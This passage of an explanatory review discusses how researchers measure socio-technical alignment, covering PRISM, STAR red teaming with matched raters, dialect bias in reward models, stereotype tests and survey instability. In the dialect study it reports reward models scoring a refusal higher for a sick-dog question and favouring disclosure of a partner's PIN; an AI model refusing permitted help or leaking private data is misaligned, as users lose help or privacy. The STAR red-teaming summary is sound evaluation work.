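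Some of this movement is probably chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were hard to separate, so a small regional sample could reorder them even if tastes didn't differ by region. People from different places may also ask about different things. The ranking used a balanced number of conversations of each type, but their topics could still differ. Groups of nearly identical messages provide better evidence of personal disagreement, because individuals' preferences still differed when they asked about the same thing. In one such group, seven religious and seven non-religious participants all asked whether God exists.

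The most useful experiment tested how one group's choice of model affects other people. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew a panel of raters, let it pick its favourite model, and calculated how much everyone else liked that model. All-male panels tended to choose models that other people liked less. In the American sample, panels of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better than representative panels of 100 for the population as a whole, but worse for people who were not white.

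An invented example shows how both can be true. A population has a majority of 80 people, who rate model X 80 and model Y 74 on average, and a minority of 20, who rate X 50 and Y 70. The overall averages are 74 for X and 73.2 for Y. A panel drawn from the majority sees a six-point lead for X and nearly always picks it. A representative panel sees a lead of less than one point, so it will often pick Y by chance. The majority panel therefore picks the model with the higher overall average more often, but the minority rates that model 20 points lower than the alternative.

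No model was everyone's first choice. In the American sample, even the most popular model was preferred only 45% of the time when it appeared among the four opening replies, though this is well above the 25% expected by chance. Participants who preferred another reply may still have found this one acceptable, so the figure shows disagreement over which reply is best rather than widespread dissatisfaction.

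### Preferences that raters had no chance to express

Raters' choices can reveal differences in their values only if the replies they choose between express different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that existing preference data, PRISM included, mostly do not meet this condition. Someone grieving may want a chatbot to draw on their faith, but if all four replies are secular, their choice cannot show it.

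Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies written to express opposing values, such as religious tradition against secular reasoning, or economic security against self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But the 21 language models they tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive replies in English. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary replies contained at least one traditional reply. Asking a model for four replies representing "diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

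They then tried to train models towards each of the opposing values. Models trained on PRISM's original replies beat the untrained ones only about as often as expected by chance, while those trained on the deliberately varied replies won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. An AI judge chose the preferred reply in every case, so the experiment tests PRISM's replies and not its participants' ratings. The result is compatible with the shifts in PRISM's rankings, because replies that express similar values can still differ in other ways that people notice. For instance, Kirk and colleagues found that participants rated refusals lower.

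Zhang and colleagues used varied replies to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people compared the same set of replies, so researchers can see how people disagree. In PRISM, participants wrote their own opening messages, so such overlap happened only by coincidence.

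*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* lists another dataset, SPICA, which instead groups Americans by party (Democrat or Republican) and by whether they regularly take part in religious activities. SPICA's scenarios come from PRISM.

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, cover more countries by using survey answers instead of raters. They took the answers of 100 people from each of 20 countries in an international values survey, and had language models turn each person's answers into everyday dilemmas with a preferred and a rejected reply, producing about 500,000 comparisons. Training on these comparisons brought models closer to the cultural profiles of five test countries, as measured by a different survey. In blind comparisons, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' replies more typical of their country's values.

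However, none of the 2,000 people in the dataset read the replies they are said to prefer. A language model inferred their preferences, and such inferences can exaggerate national differences, as Anthropic's model did when asked to answer as a Russian. Agarwal and colleagues checked for stereotypes by hand and found that much of the variation within each country remained. But their evaluators judged which reply was "typical" of the country, and someone can correctly call a reply typical while disliking it. PLURAL is therefore a cheap way to give a model a country's average values, but it can't replace PRISM as evidence of what people want from a chatbot.

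### STAR: matching raters to the people discussed

PRISM's participants mostly judged which replies they liked. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) asked raters whether a reply did harm, and chose many of them because they belonged to the group the reply might harm. The name stands for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red Teaming". Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults before others do.

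Weidinger and colleagues justify the word "socio-technical" by citing Selbst's argument that an AI system needs people as well as machines to work as intended. For red teaming, they take this to mean that the testers' social identities matter, as do the social structures that determine what counts as a harmful stereotype and whose view of it gets heard. The "social" part of the study is thus mainly the people who test the model.

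In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of Google's unreleased or private models, each time trying to make it break one rule of a safety policy. Software varied their instructions by combining the rule, the intended use, the intensity of the attempt and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the race or gender of the people targeted. This spread the tests more evenly than letting participants choose their own targets. Members of the targeted group made half of the attempts involving hate speech and stereotypes, and other people made the rest. The two groups' success rates did not differ significantly.

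Two more people then read each conversation and rated whether the model had broken the rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". Medical professionals judged medical conversations, fact-checkers judged those on public affairs, and members of the targeted group normally judged those involving hate speech or stereotypes. For comparison, people outside the group judged some of the hate speech and stereotype conversations.

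| Rule | Outsiders who thought the model broke it | Group members who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant. For the two rules together, the paper gives 45% for group members but two figures for outsiders, 30% in the text and 39% in a table. Neither looks like an average of 41% and 41%, so the separate figures for each rule are safer to use.

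The effect of matching is clearer in the reasons raters gave. Group members more often objected when the model referred to their group indirectly or used a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive a user had said. They were also more likely to excuse a conversation because the model had refused or added a disclaimer.

Whether group members are *better* judges is a separate question. Weidinger and colleagues argue that personal experience is a form of expertise, and that people have a special claim to decide what offends them. The second argument is stronger, because the study has no independent measure of harm for checking anyone's accuracy. The comparison between members and outsiders is also slightly uneven, because only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both. Comparing the two groups' ratings of just those conversations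 would rule out the possibility that members received worse ones.

If the first two ratings in STAR are at least two steps apart, a third person, the arbitrator, reads the conversation and both explanations, then gives their own rating and reasons. The arbitrator must meet the same matching rules, and the researchers keep all three judgments. For example, one rater might answer "definitely" because the model told a story full of stereotypes, while the other answers "definitely not" because the story was fiction. Averaging their answers would give a rating in the middle of the scale, which neither of them chose. The arbitrator can instead decide whether fiction should count, and the developer learns that the policy is unclear on this point.

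Two raters who are both slightly unsure can reach opposite verdicts without triggering arbitration, because "probably" and "probably not" are only one step apart. Yet these may be the cases where a policy most needs clarifying.

### Rejected Dialects: keeping the meaning and changing the English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examines how reward models score people's language, whereas in PRISM and STAR people judge a model. The study compares African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, with White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for what is often called Standard American English.

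One study began with 1,843 items from RewardBench, each containing a prompt, a better reply and a worse one. A program rewrote all three parts in African American Language, using ten rules for grammar and ten for spelling words as people pronounce them. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" If a reward model responds only to meaning, it should rank the replies in the same order in both versions.

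All 17 reward models in the study did worse on the rewritten items. Their accuracy in scoring the better reply higher fell by about four percentage points on average, or roughly 74 more mistakes in 1,843 items. The drop ranged from one point to seven and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In the PIN example, one reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored a reply that disclosed the number higher in the rewritten version. Errors could also make a model less helpful. When someone asked where to have a sick dog put down, another reward model scored a sympathetic reply higher in mainstream English, but scored a refusal higher when both replies were in African American Language.

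Mire and colleagues separately measured whether texts in African American Language received lower scores than their mainstream equivalents. Such a score gap can exist without an accuracy gap. Suppose the better of two replies scores 3 in mainstream English and the worse one scores 1. If rewriting both in African American Language lowers the scores to 2 and 0, the better reply still scores higher. If it lowers them to 0.5 and 0.8, the worse reply scores higher, and the reward model has made a mistake.

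Cohen's *d* expresses the score gap as the average difference divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. All 17 models favoured mainstream English on the rewritten RewardBench replies, with *d* ranging from 0.44 to 1.03. But on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant preference.

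The conflict between these results weakens the claim that reward models generally penalise the dialect. Speakers of African American Language rated texts from the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One rewritten reply contains the word "uploat". Odd spelling may be what lowers the score for such a word, and it would also lower the score for a badly typed message in mainstream English. Testing mainstream texts with equally unusual spelling would help show whether the spelling or the dialect lowers the scores. The texts that people wrote have a different weakness, because most were social media posts and the reward models scored them without a prompt.

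The study also mixed the dialects of prompt and reply. Even after a prompt in African American Language, every reward model gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English. This could teach a chatbot to answer everyone in mainstream English, but it isn't clear that users would want replies in their own dialect. Mire and colleagues cite research in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

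The accuracy gap is more worrying than the score gap, because people who write differently still need good advice. But it too depends on an assumption, that the better reply remains better after rewriting. Nobody asked speakers of African American Language to choose between the rewritten replies.

### How opposite stereotypes cancel

Like Elle's stereotype tests, the study by Ghazaryan and Dönmez changes what a reply implies about a social group. The researchers convert existing tests, including StereoSet, into pairs of competing replies and record which reply scores higher. One pair about a Hispanic professor is "He came here illegally" and "He is a legal citizen."

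To summarise many such choices, they use directional log-odds:

log-odds = ln(number of anti-stereotypes chosen / number of stereotypes chosen)

A negative score means that the reward model chose stereotypes more often than their opposites, a positive score means the reverse, and zero means that it chose both equally often. If a reward model chooses the stereotype in seven of ten items about gender but only three of ten about race, its log-odds are −0.85 for gender and +0.85 for race. Its overall score is zero, because it chose ten of each across the 20 items.

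Something very similar happened with a popular reward model called Skywork-8B. The counts below follow from the log-odds that the paper reports.

| Category | Items | Anti-stereotypes chosen | Share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 88 | 36% | −0.560 |
| Profession | 827 | 349 | 42% | −0.315 |
| Race | 976 | 558 | 57% | +0.289 |
| Religion | 78 | 47 | 60% | +0.416 |
| All | 2,123 | 1,042 | 49% | −0.037 |

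Weighting the four categories equally would not expose the problem, since their average log-odds is also about −0.04. The figure for religion is the least certain because that category has so few items.

The same cancellation could happen within a category, for instance if a reward model favoured stereotypes about one ethnic group and avoided those about another. Separate totals for each category may also not show the effects of combining categories. In STAR, neither race nor gender alone significantly affected how often the model produced stereotypes, but it produced more about women of colour than about white men.

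Two tests of the same category can give different results. WinoGender uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash" and the same sentence with "she". A reward model called ArmoRM-8B showed almost no overall preference for either pronoun. On StereoSet, it chose the stereotype in 161 of the 242 gender items, the most of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. So a reward model can treat "he" and "she" almost equally on average and still favour stereotyped descriptions of men and women.

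A reward model can also avoid stereotypes by ignoring the conversation. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore compared each stereotype with StereoSet's irrelevant sentence. Four of the five models chose the relevant sentence in 87% to 95% of cases, even though it was a stereotype. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, chose the irrelevant sentence 56% of the time. It was also the only one of the five that clearly avoided stereotypes overall, which may be partly because it handles context poorly.

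That finding depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B chose the relevant sentence about 87% of the time. Its share of anti-stereotypes fell from 59% to 45%, so a model that had seemed to avoid stereotypes now seemed to favour them slightly. Wording had an even larger effect in a test of everyday morality, where the reward model INF-ORM-70B picked the acceptable action in 39% of pairs when the prompt was a fixed yes-or-no question and in 99.6% when it was a request to describe an acceptable action. The preference for gender stereotypes is more robust. Wherever it was clear, it kept its direction under both wordings, and it was significant in 12 of 16 dedicated reward models.

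### What each design can find

The benefits office's chatbot could have several faults that a group alignment score would miss, and each would call for a different test.

| Fault in the chatbot or its reward model | Design most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| Many people in one community would rather use another model | Ratings from different groups, as in PRISM |
| Compliments about an ethnic group's work ethic offend its members | Raters matched to the group discussed, as in STAR |
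| Claimants who write in African American Language get worse advice | The same items in two dialects |
| Replies that assume carers are women score higher | Matched replies with and without a stereotype |

PRISM can uncover preferences that researchers hadn't thought to test, because participants choose the subject and don't have to explain why they like a reply. But each participant sees only the replies to their own message. If a claimant writes in African American Language and would have received better advice by asking the same question in mainstream English, she can't know that, and researchers can't infer it from her low rating. The dialect comparison isolates the effect of dialect by keeping the meaning of the message the same.

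STAR's raters can recognise an insult that no dataset contains, including one that outsiders take for a compliment. They are less suited to finding a mild but persistent bias. A single reply that calls a carer "she" may be unobjectionable, and the bias shows only when someone counts hundreds of choices between matched replies. That count covers only the stereotypes that the test's designers wrote down.

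Researchers could also combine the designs by asking speakers of African American Language to choose between the dialect study's rewritten replies and explain their choices, as STAR's raters did. Their answers would show whether the four-point loss of accuracy is a failure to follow these speakers' preferences, or whether the original labels no longer fit some of the rewritten replies.

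## Whether comparing social groups is enough to be socio-technical

The studies of surveys, raters and dialects all compare how a model resembles or treats different social groups, and some of the researchers call this work socio-technical. Someone who reserves the word for whole systems could object as follows:

1. A socio-technical claim is about a system in use, including the people and rules that the technology works through.
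2. These studies examine a model's scores or answers outside any use.
3. They therefore measure a technical object with social categories.

On this view, comparing a reward model with 60 groups uses data about real people, but it does not show what happens when people use the system.

### Testing the argument

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "socio-technical" means. It is true in fairness research, where the system includes the judge as well as the risk score, but not under Dönmez and Falenska's definition, which concerns whether a model's behaviour is socially desirable. A study can meet that definition without observing anyone using the model. The argument can therefore show that these researchers' results don't support conclusions about a whole system, but not that they misuse the word in every sense.

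Those conclusions matter because harm often has several causes. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University distinguishes a hazard, the possibility of future harm, from harm that has already happened. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities treated the broken levee as the hazard and built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay argues that AI regulation makes a similar mistake when it concentrates on testing models. For example, long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training, so a guardrail that works on a single message may fail after hours of conversation.

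The comparison with Katrina shows that a tester who examines one component can't tell how much harm remains. Work on components still isn't wasted, since a stronger levee keeps water out.

The second premise is accurate for most survey comparisons, in which nobody needs the answer for anything. It is less accurate for PRISM, whose participants chose their own topics and talked to the models, but they were paid to take part, and the researchers did not track what they did with the replies.

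Testing a chatbot "in use" can mean testing the product as companies deliver it or testing what happens when people act on its answers. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, did only the first. He questioned chatbots twice a day for 30 days through the same websites that ordinary customers use, so the test covered any changes the companies made without notice.

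A different weakness of the conclusion is that it assumes the model is purely technical. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that every language model is a model of some variety of language, the one its training texts represent. Linguists define varieties partly by the social background of their speakers and writers. A developer who collects texts mainly from one group has therefore made a social choice, even if unintentionally. It would be more accurate to conclude that researchers who compare groups are studying one part of a socio-technical system, and that this part is itself partly social.

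### Is a reward model a link in the system?

The best reply to the objection is that an auditor who examines a reward model is examining one of the places where an institution's choices enter the technology. In RLHF, a company's choice of raters and instructions affects the product through the reward model. Elle adds that developers also use the reward model to evaluate language models, so the preferences it encodes may influence which model a company releases.

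This is a good reason to audit reward models, but an auditor who wants to show that they carry social choices into products has to examine both where their opinions come from and whether those opinions reach the language models trained with them. Elle's study did not trace the opinions to particular raters or train a language model to find out which would survive. The first gap is serious because, as Christian and colleagues found, a reward model's values also depend on the language model it was built from. An auditor who finds that a reward model resembles one group therefore can't assume that its raters caused the resemblance.

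Elle also recommends that developers check for social bias in the intended application before using a particular reward model to train a language model for it. This sensible advice implies that the reward scores alone are not enough.

Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that machine learning researchers should state and defend their "social claims", meaning claims about a method's benefits to society or what it will enable people to do. They think that even theoretical papers can make such claims implicitly. In their view, the claims are socio-technical by nature, but researchers usually support them only with numbers about a model's performance. They would probably disagree that Elle has no such claim to defend just because Elle never calls the study socio-technical.

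Their main example is Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a face recognition error. Researchers had described such technology as convenient and nearly as accurate as humans. An accuracy figure might be correct for a set of test photographs, but it can't show whether police will check a match before arresting someone.

Kou and her co-authors also warn against assuming that researchers can close the gap between claim and reality simply by adding more social factors. This warning applies to group comparisons. Adding 60 demographic groups to a test makes it more informative about people, but the researcher still has to defend any claim about how the model will affect them.

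Researchers who can't assess a social benefit are free not to promise it. This answers scientists who would object that they have no training in social questions and that their job is to build models that perform well. Kou and colleagues' argument is weaker on causation, because they leave tracing particular harms to particular claims for later work. The Williams case shows that a claim can differ from reality, but not that the claim led to the arrest.

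### Answers that change with the question

Even as a study of one component, a group comparison is only useful if the component gives reasonably stable answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues tested this in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They gave it to ten language models without insisting on an answer. The most compliant model gave a valid answer to about 76% of the statements, and several gave none. They then tried more forceful instructions, such as telling the model to choose "or I will lose my job".

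They next asked two of the models for their opinions in ten slightly different wordings, such as "view" instead of "thoughts". Mistral 7B contradicted itself on 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 on 23. Finally, they asked for free text, such as a blog post, and required a clear stance. Mistral mostly agreed with 23 statements in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and GPT-3.5 did the same with 19. Neither model did the reverse on any statement, which suggests that the format itself pushed the answers in one direction.

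Labels can have a similar effect. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found that all of them were biased for or against whichever answer was labelled A. Suppose a model answers a two-option question with A 70% of the time, whatever A stands for. If A is "agree", the model appears to agree 70% of the time. If the researcher swaps the two answers, the model appears to agree 30% of the time. Averaging over both orders gives 50%, which correctly shows that the model has no preference between the answers.

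When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over many orders in this way, the answers of models without instruction training were almost evenly spread on every question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. These questions are a slightly unfair test because they ask about things a model doesn't have, such as a sex or health insurance. However, the researchers also found related problems in models' answers to opinion surveys.

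These models are now old, so retests matter. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, changed the wording, layout, labels and order of questions for models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, though they don't report the exact model versions. For each question, they calculated the share of variants that received the most common answer. This share averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about opinions and values. When only the order of the options changed, the averages fell to 0.485 and 0.328.

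The figures for order may be unreliable. The 0.485 for factual questions is surprisingly low, since a model that can answer a factual question correctly should choose that answer wherever it appears. The paper describes tracking the correct answer through each reordering "when one exists", but opinion questions have no correct answer to track. If the researchers compared letters without translating them back into answers, a perfectly consistent model would look inconsistent. Leaving out the changes of order raises the averages to about 0.91 for factual questions and 0.86 for opinion questions. Opinion questions are still less stable, but the problem looks much smaller.

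How researchers collect a model's answers also matters. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared four small open models with respondents in the World Values Survey. He measured distance as the average squared difference between the model's and the country's mean answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Distances between countries ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. When Mistral 7B explained its reasoning first and Libovický sampled many answers, its distance from Americans was 0.022. When he took just the most probable response to the same prompt, the distance was 0.188. The first method therefore made the model look like a Western country, while the second put it much further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians.

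There is also evidence that models' answers can remain stable when prompts are reworded. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on parliamentary motions. Paraphrasing the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes, but the votes of larger models such as GPT-4o-mini were very stable, and the overall political pattern stayed the same for every model. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the standard deviation of answers across five wordings of a values questionnaire was 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in realistic scenarios. Models may therefore be more consistent when making decisions than when describing their values.

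Vasilyev's results are the most recent and the most favourable. He asked Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash 3.6 and Mistral's chatbot to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. Two configurations gave the same action opposite signs on the same day in only 4.3% of comparisons. Changing the order of the actions seems to have moved the scores by at most 0.2 points on average.

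This is good evidence that recent chatbots can give stable political judgments. But the task differs from an opinion survey because the prompt defined the scale in detail and told the chatbots to rely on empirical evidence. The service could also change without warning. On six days Claude Sonnet 5 reported a later knowledge cutoff than usual, and its scores changed on exactly those days. So even a stable measurement may apply only to the version tested that week.

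Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which cover only the setting tested. For example, a researcher could report that a model gave mostly liberal answers to Pew's multiple-choice questions without concluding that the model is liberal. That advice still holds for newer models, though it may now be less urgent.

### What a demographic group can stand for

Even when answers are stable, researchers must still choose what to compare them with. Demographic groups are convenient because pollsters record them, but age or nationality is often a poor guide to someone's values. When Pew asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, 41% in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia preferred the economy. If we assume for simplicity that everyone else chose democracy, two randomly chosen Americans would give the same answer 52% of the time, an American and a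 Turk 50%, and an American and a Russian 44%. On this question, knowing that two people are both American hardly helps predict whether they agree.

Zhang and colleagues' survey found wide disagreement within countries, and *Readable, Faithful, Used* found that demographic prompts had a weak effect. Both results suggest that a developer who wants to know whether users prefer religious or secular advice would do better to ask them than to infer it from their country.

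The defence is that researchers don't always use groups to stand for values. If a chatbot gives worse advice to speakers of African American Language, those speakers have a reason to complain whether or not they share any values. Grieve and colleagues explain that a model trained on too little of a group's language will probably process that group's messages less accurately. In such cases, comparing groups directly identifies who is badly served. Demographic categories are therefore much better for studying unequal treatment than for studying what people value.

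Disagreement within groups also affects the group alignment score. As the worked example showed, a model with no preferences will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real data, including the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues used. Santurkar's team had reported that models trained without human feedback were closest to moderates, people on low incomes, Protestants and Catholics. Within each trait, such as income or religion, these groups had the most evenly spread answers. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom the models represented poorly, had the least evenly spread answers.

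This undermines the explanation that the models had learned more from texts by people on low incomes. It also strengthens the suspicion that Elle's reward models ranked groups alike partly because their scores were nearly flat, though nobody has tested that directly. Three models trained with unusually large amounts of computing power did not fit the pattern before Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for answer order, so the pattern may be weaker in today's models, which are larger still.

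A question-by-question score also ignores how people combine their opinions, the problem that *Beyond Marginal Distributions* raised. Libovický compared the correlations between answers in the models' responses with those in the survey. The Mistral setting that best matched Americans' average answers came close to them, but the distance between its correlations and the survey's was 1.62, larger than the distances of 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations.

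Researchers can reduce both problems by reporting how a model with no preferences would score, and by comparing combinations of answers as well as single ones. The score is then at least a fair description of how closely a model resembles a divided group.

### Should a model match anyone?

A model that scores higher for matching a group's beliefs is not necessarily a better model. Suppose 30% of a group wrongly believe that the carers' allowance is only for people who have given up work. A benefits office chatbot that matched the group's beliefs would misinform three claimants in ten. Santurkar and colleagues pointed out that the same problem arises with prejudice. Vasilyev also notes that it is unclear which group, if any, a model should agree with.

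A model's opinions also don't determine its effect on people's opinions. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports two experiments in which 19,145 people encountered political arguments from seven models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A model whose answers closely matched the public's opinions could still be very good at changing people's minds when asked to, and surveying its answers would not detect this.

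The defence of comparing social groups is that researchers can use a group alignment score as a warning without treating 1 as the goal. If a chatbot is much closer to one group than another, a developer has a reason to look at the replies that cause the difference. Some will be factual, and those should stay the same for everyone. Others may assume that paid work matters more than family, and the developer can ask whether a public office should take that position. The score helps developers find such questions, but people still have to decide the answers.

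### Where the ambiguity enters a study

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, help explain how one word can lead to such different measurements. They argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social science measurement, and adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. In this framework, researchers start with a *background concept*, which includes everything people might mean by a term. They narrow it to a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition of which observable things count. They then build an *instrument*, such as a questionnaire or instructions for raters, and use it to obtain measurements.

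For example, "demeaning text" could mean many things. A systematised concept might specify which groups to consider and which patterns to count, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Researchers should decide whether linguists, crowdworkers or members of the groups will do the counting only after they have specified the concept. Wallach and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. They give the example of StereoSet, which defined "stereotype" only in general terms and left crowdworkers to rely on their own understanding. Some crowdworkers might count a true generalisation as a stereotype while others would not.

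"Socio-technical alignment" becomes ambiguous at the same point. In the benefits office, researchers could start with the same phrase and end with either of these measurements:

| Step | Desirable model behaviour | Alignment of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | "Socio-technical alignment" | "Socio-technical alignment" |
| Systematised concept | The model's opinions are equally close to both groups' | Eligible people in both groups are equally likely to receive the allowance |
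| Instrument | Survey questions and a group alignment score | Records of applications and payments |
| Measurement | 0.84 for group A, 0.50 for group B | 72% for group A, 30% for group B |

If a paper leaves out the second row, readers have to guess what connects the phrase to the number. Stating the target and the normative concept, as Dönmez and Falenska advise, would fill in much of that row.

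Writing a definition also lets other people object before anyone builds the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a disabled person who might point out that a list of demeaning patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". That person could easily see that the definition is incomplete without having an opinion about the Wasserstein distance.

The framework also provides ways to test the result. One is *discriminant validity*, which requires that a measurement not closely track something it isn't meant to measure. The group alignment score often fails this test, because it rises when a group's answers are more evenly divided. Another is *predictive validity*, which for a chatbot would require the score to predict something outside the survey, such as the advice the chatbot gives people. Röttger and colleagues' free-text experiment is discouraging, because two models'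 survey answers often failed to predict even the essays the same models wrote.

None of this means that researchers should give models social science surveys unchanged, which Wallach and colleagues explicitly warn against. Their framework also doesn't determine which column of the table a researcher ought to choose, because a badly chosen concept can still be measured well.

### What a stricter study would add

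Researchers studying alignment in the right-hand column would have to follow what happens after the chatbot replies. The Knight Institute's essay recommends that policymakers first map the technical and organisational parts that contribute to a particular harm, and involve outside experts in deciding where to intervene. For the benefits office, the map would include the chatbot, the application form, the caseworkers and the rules for the allowance.

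The office's records could then show who asked about caring for a relative, whether the chatbot mentioned the allowance, and who applied and was paid. Researchers would also need to talk to people who gave up, because a record of an unfinished form doesn't show why someone stopped. They may have found the English too difficult, for example, or trusted the chatbot's suggestion to look for a care home. Minutes or contracts might show why the office offered the form in only one language and who could change that.

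Such data are hard to get. Conversations about benefits are private, companies rarely let outsiders read them, and an office may not record which group a claimant belongs to. Vasilyev's daily questions show how much an outsider can learn about a deployed service without access to its records. The persuasion experiments show how to measure effects on people directly, but neither they nor Vasilyev's questions include an institution that acts on the results.

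The Durham coal study did include one, because it compared two ways of organising work around the same machines. A benefits office could do something similar by trying the old and retrained chatbots with both the old form and an improved one. With the figures used earlier, the share of eligible people in group B who receive the allowance would be:

| | Old form | Improved form |
|---|---|---|
| Old chatbot | 30% | 48% |
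| Retrained chatbot | 45% | 72% |

Retraining the chatbot adds 15 percentage points with the old form and 24 with the improved one. The benefit of retraining therefore depends on the form, which is not an input to the chatbot. Comparing the chatbot's opinions with group B's could not reveal this dependence.
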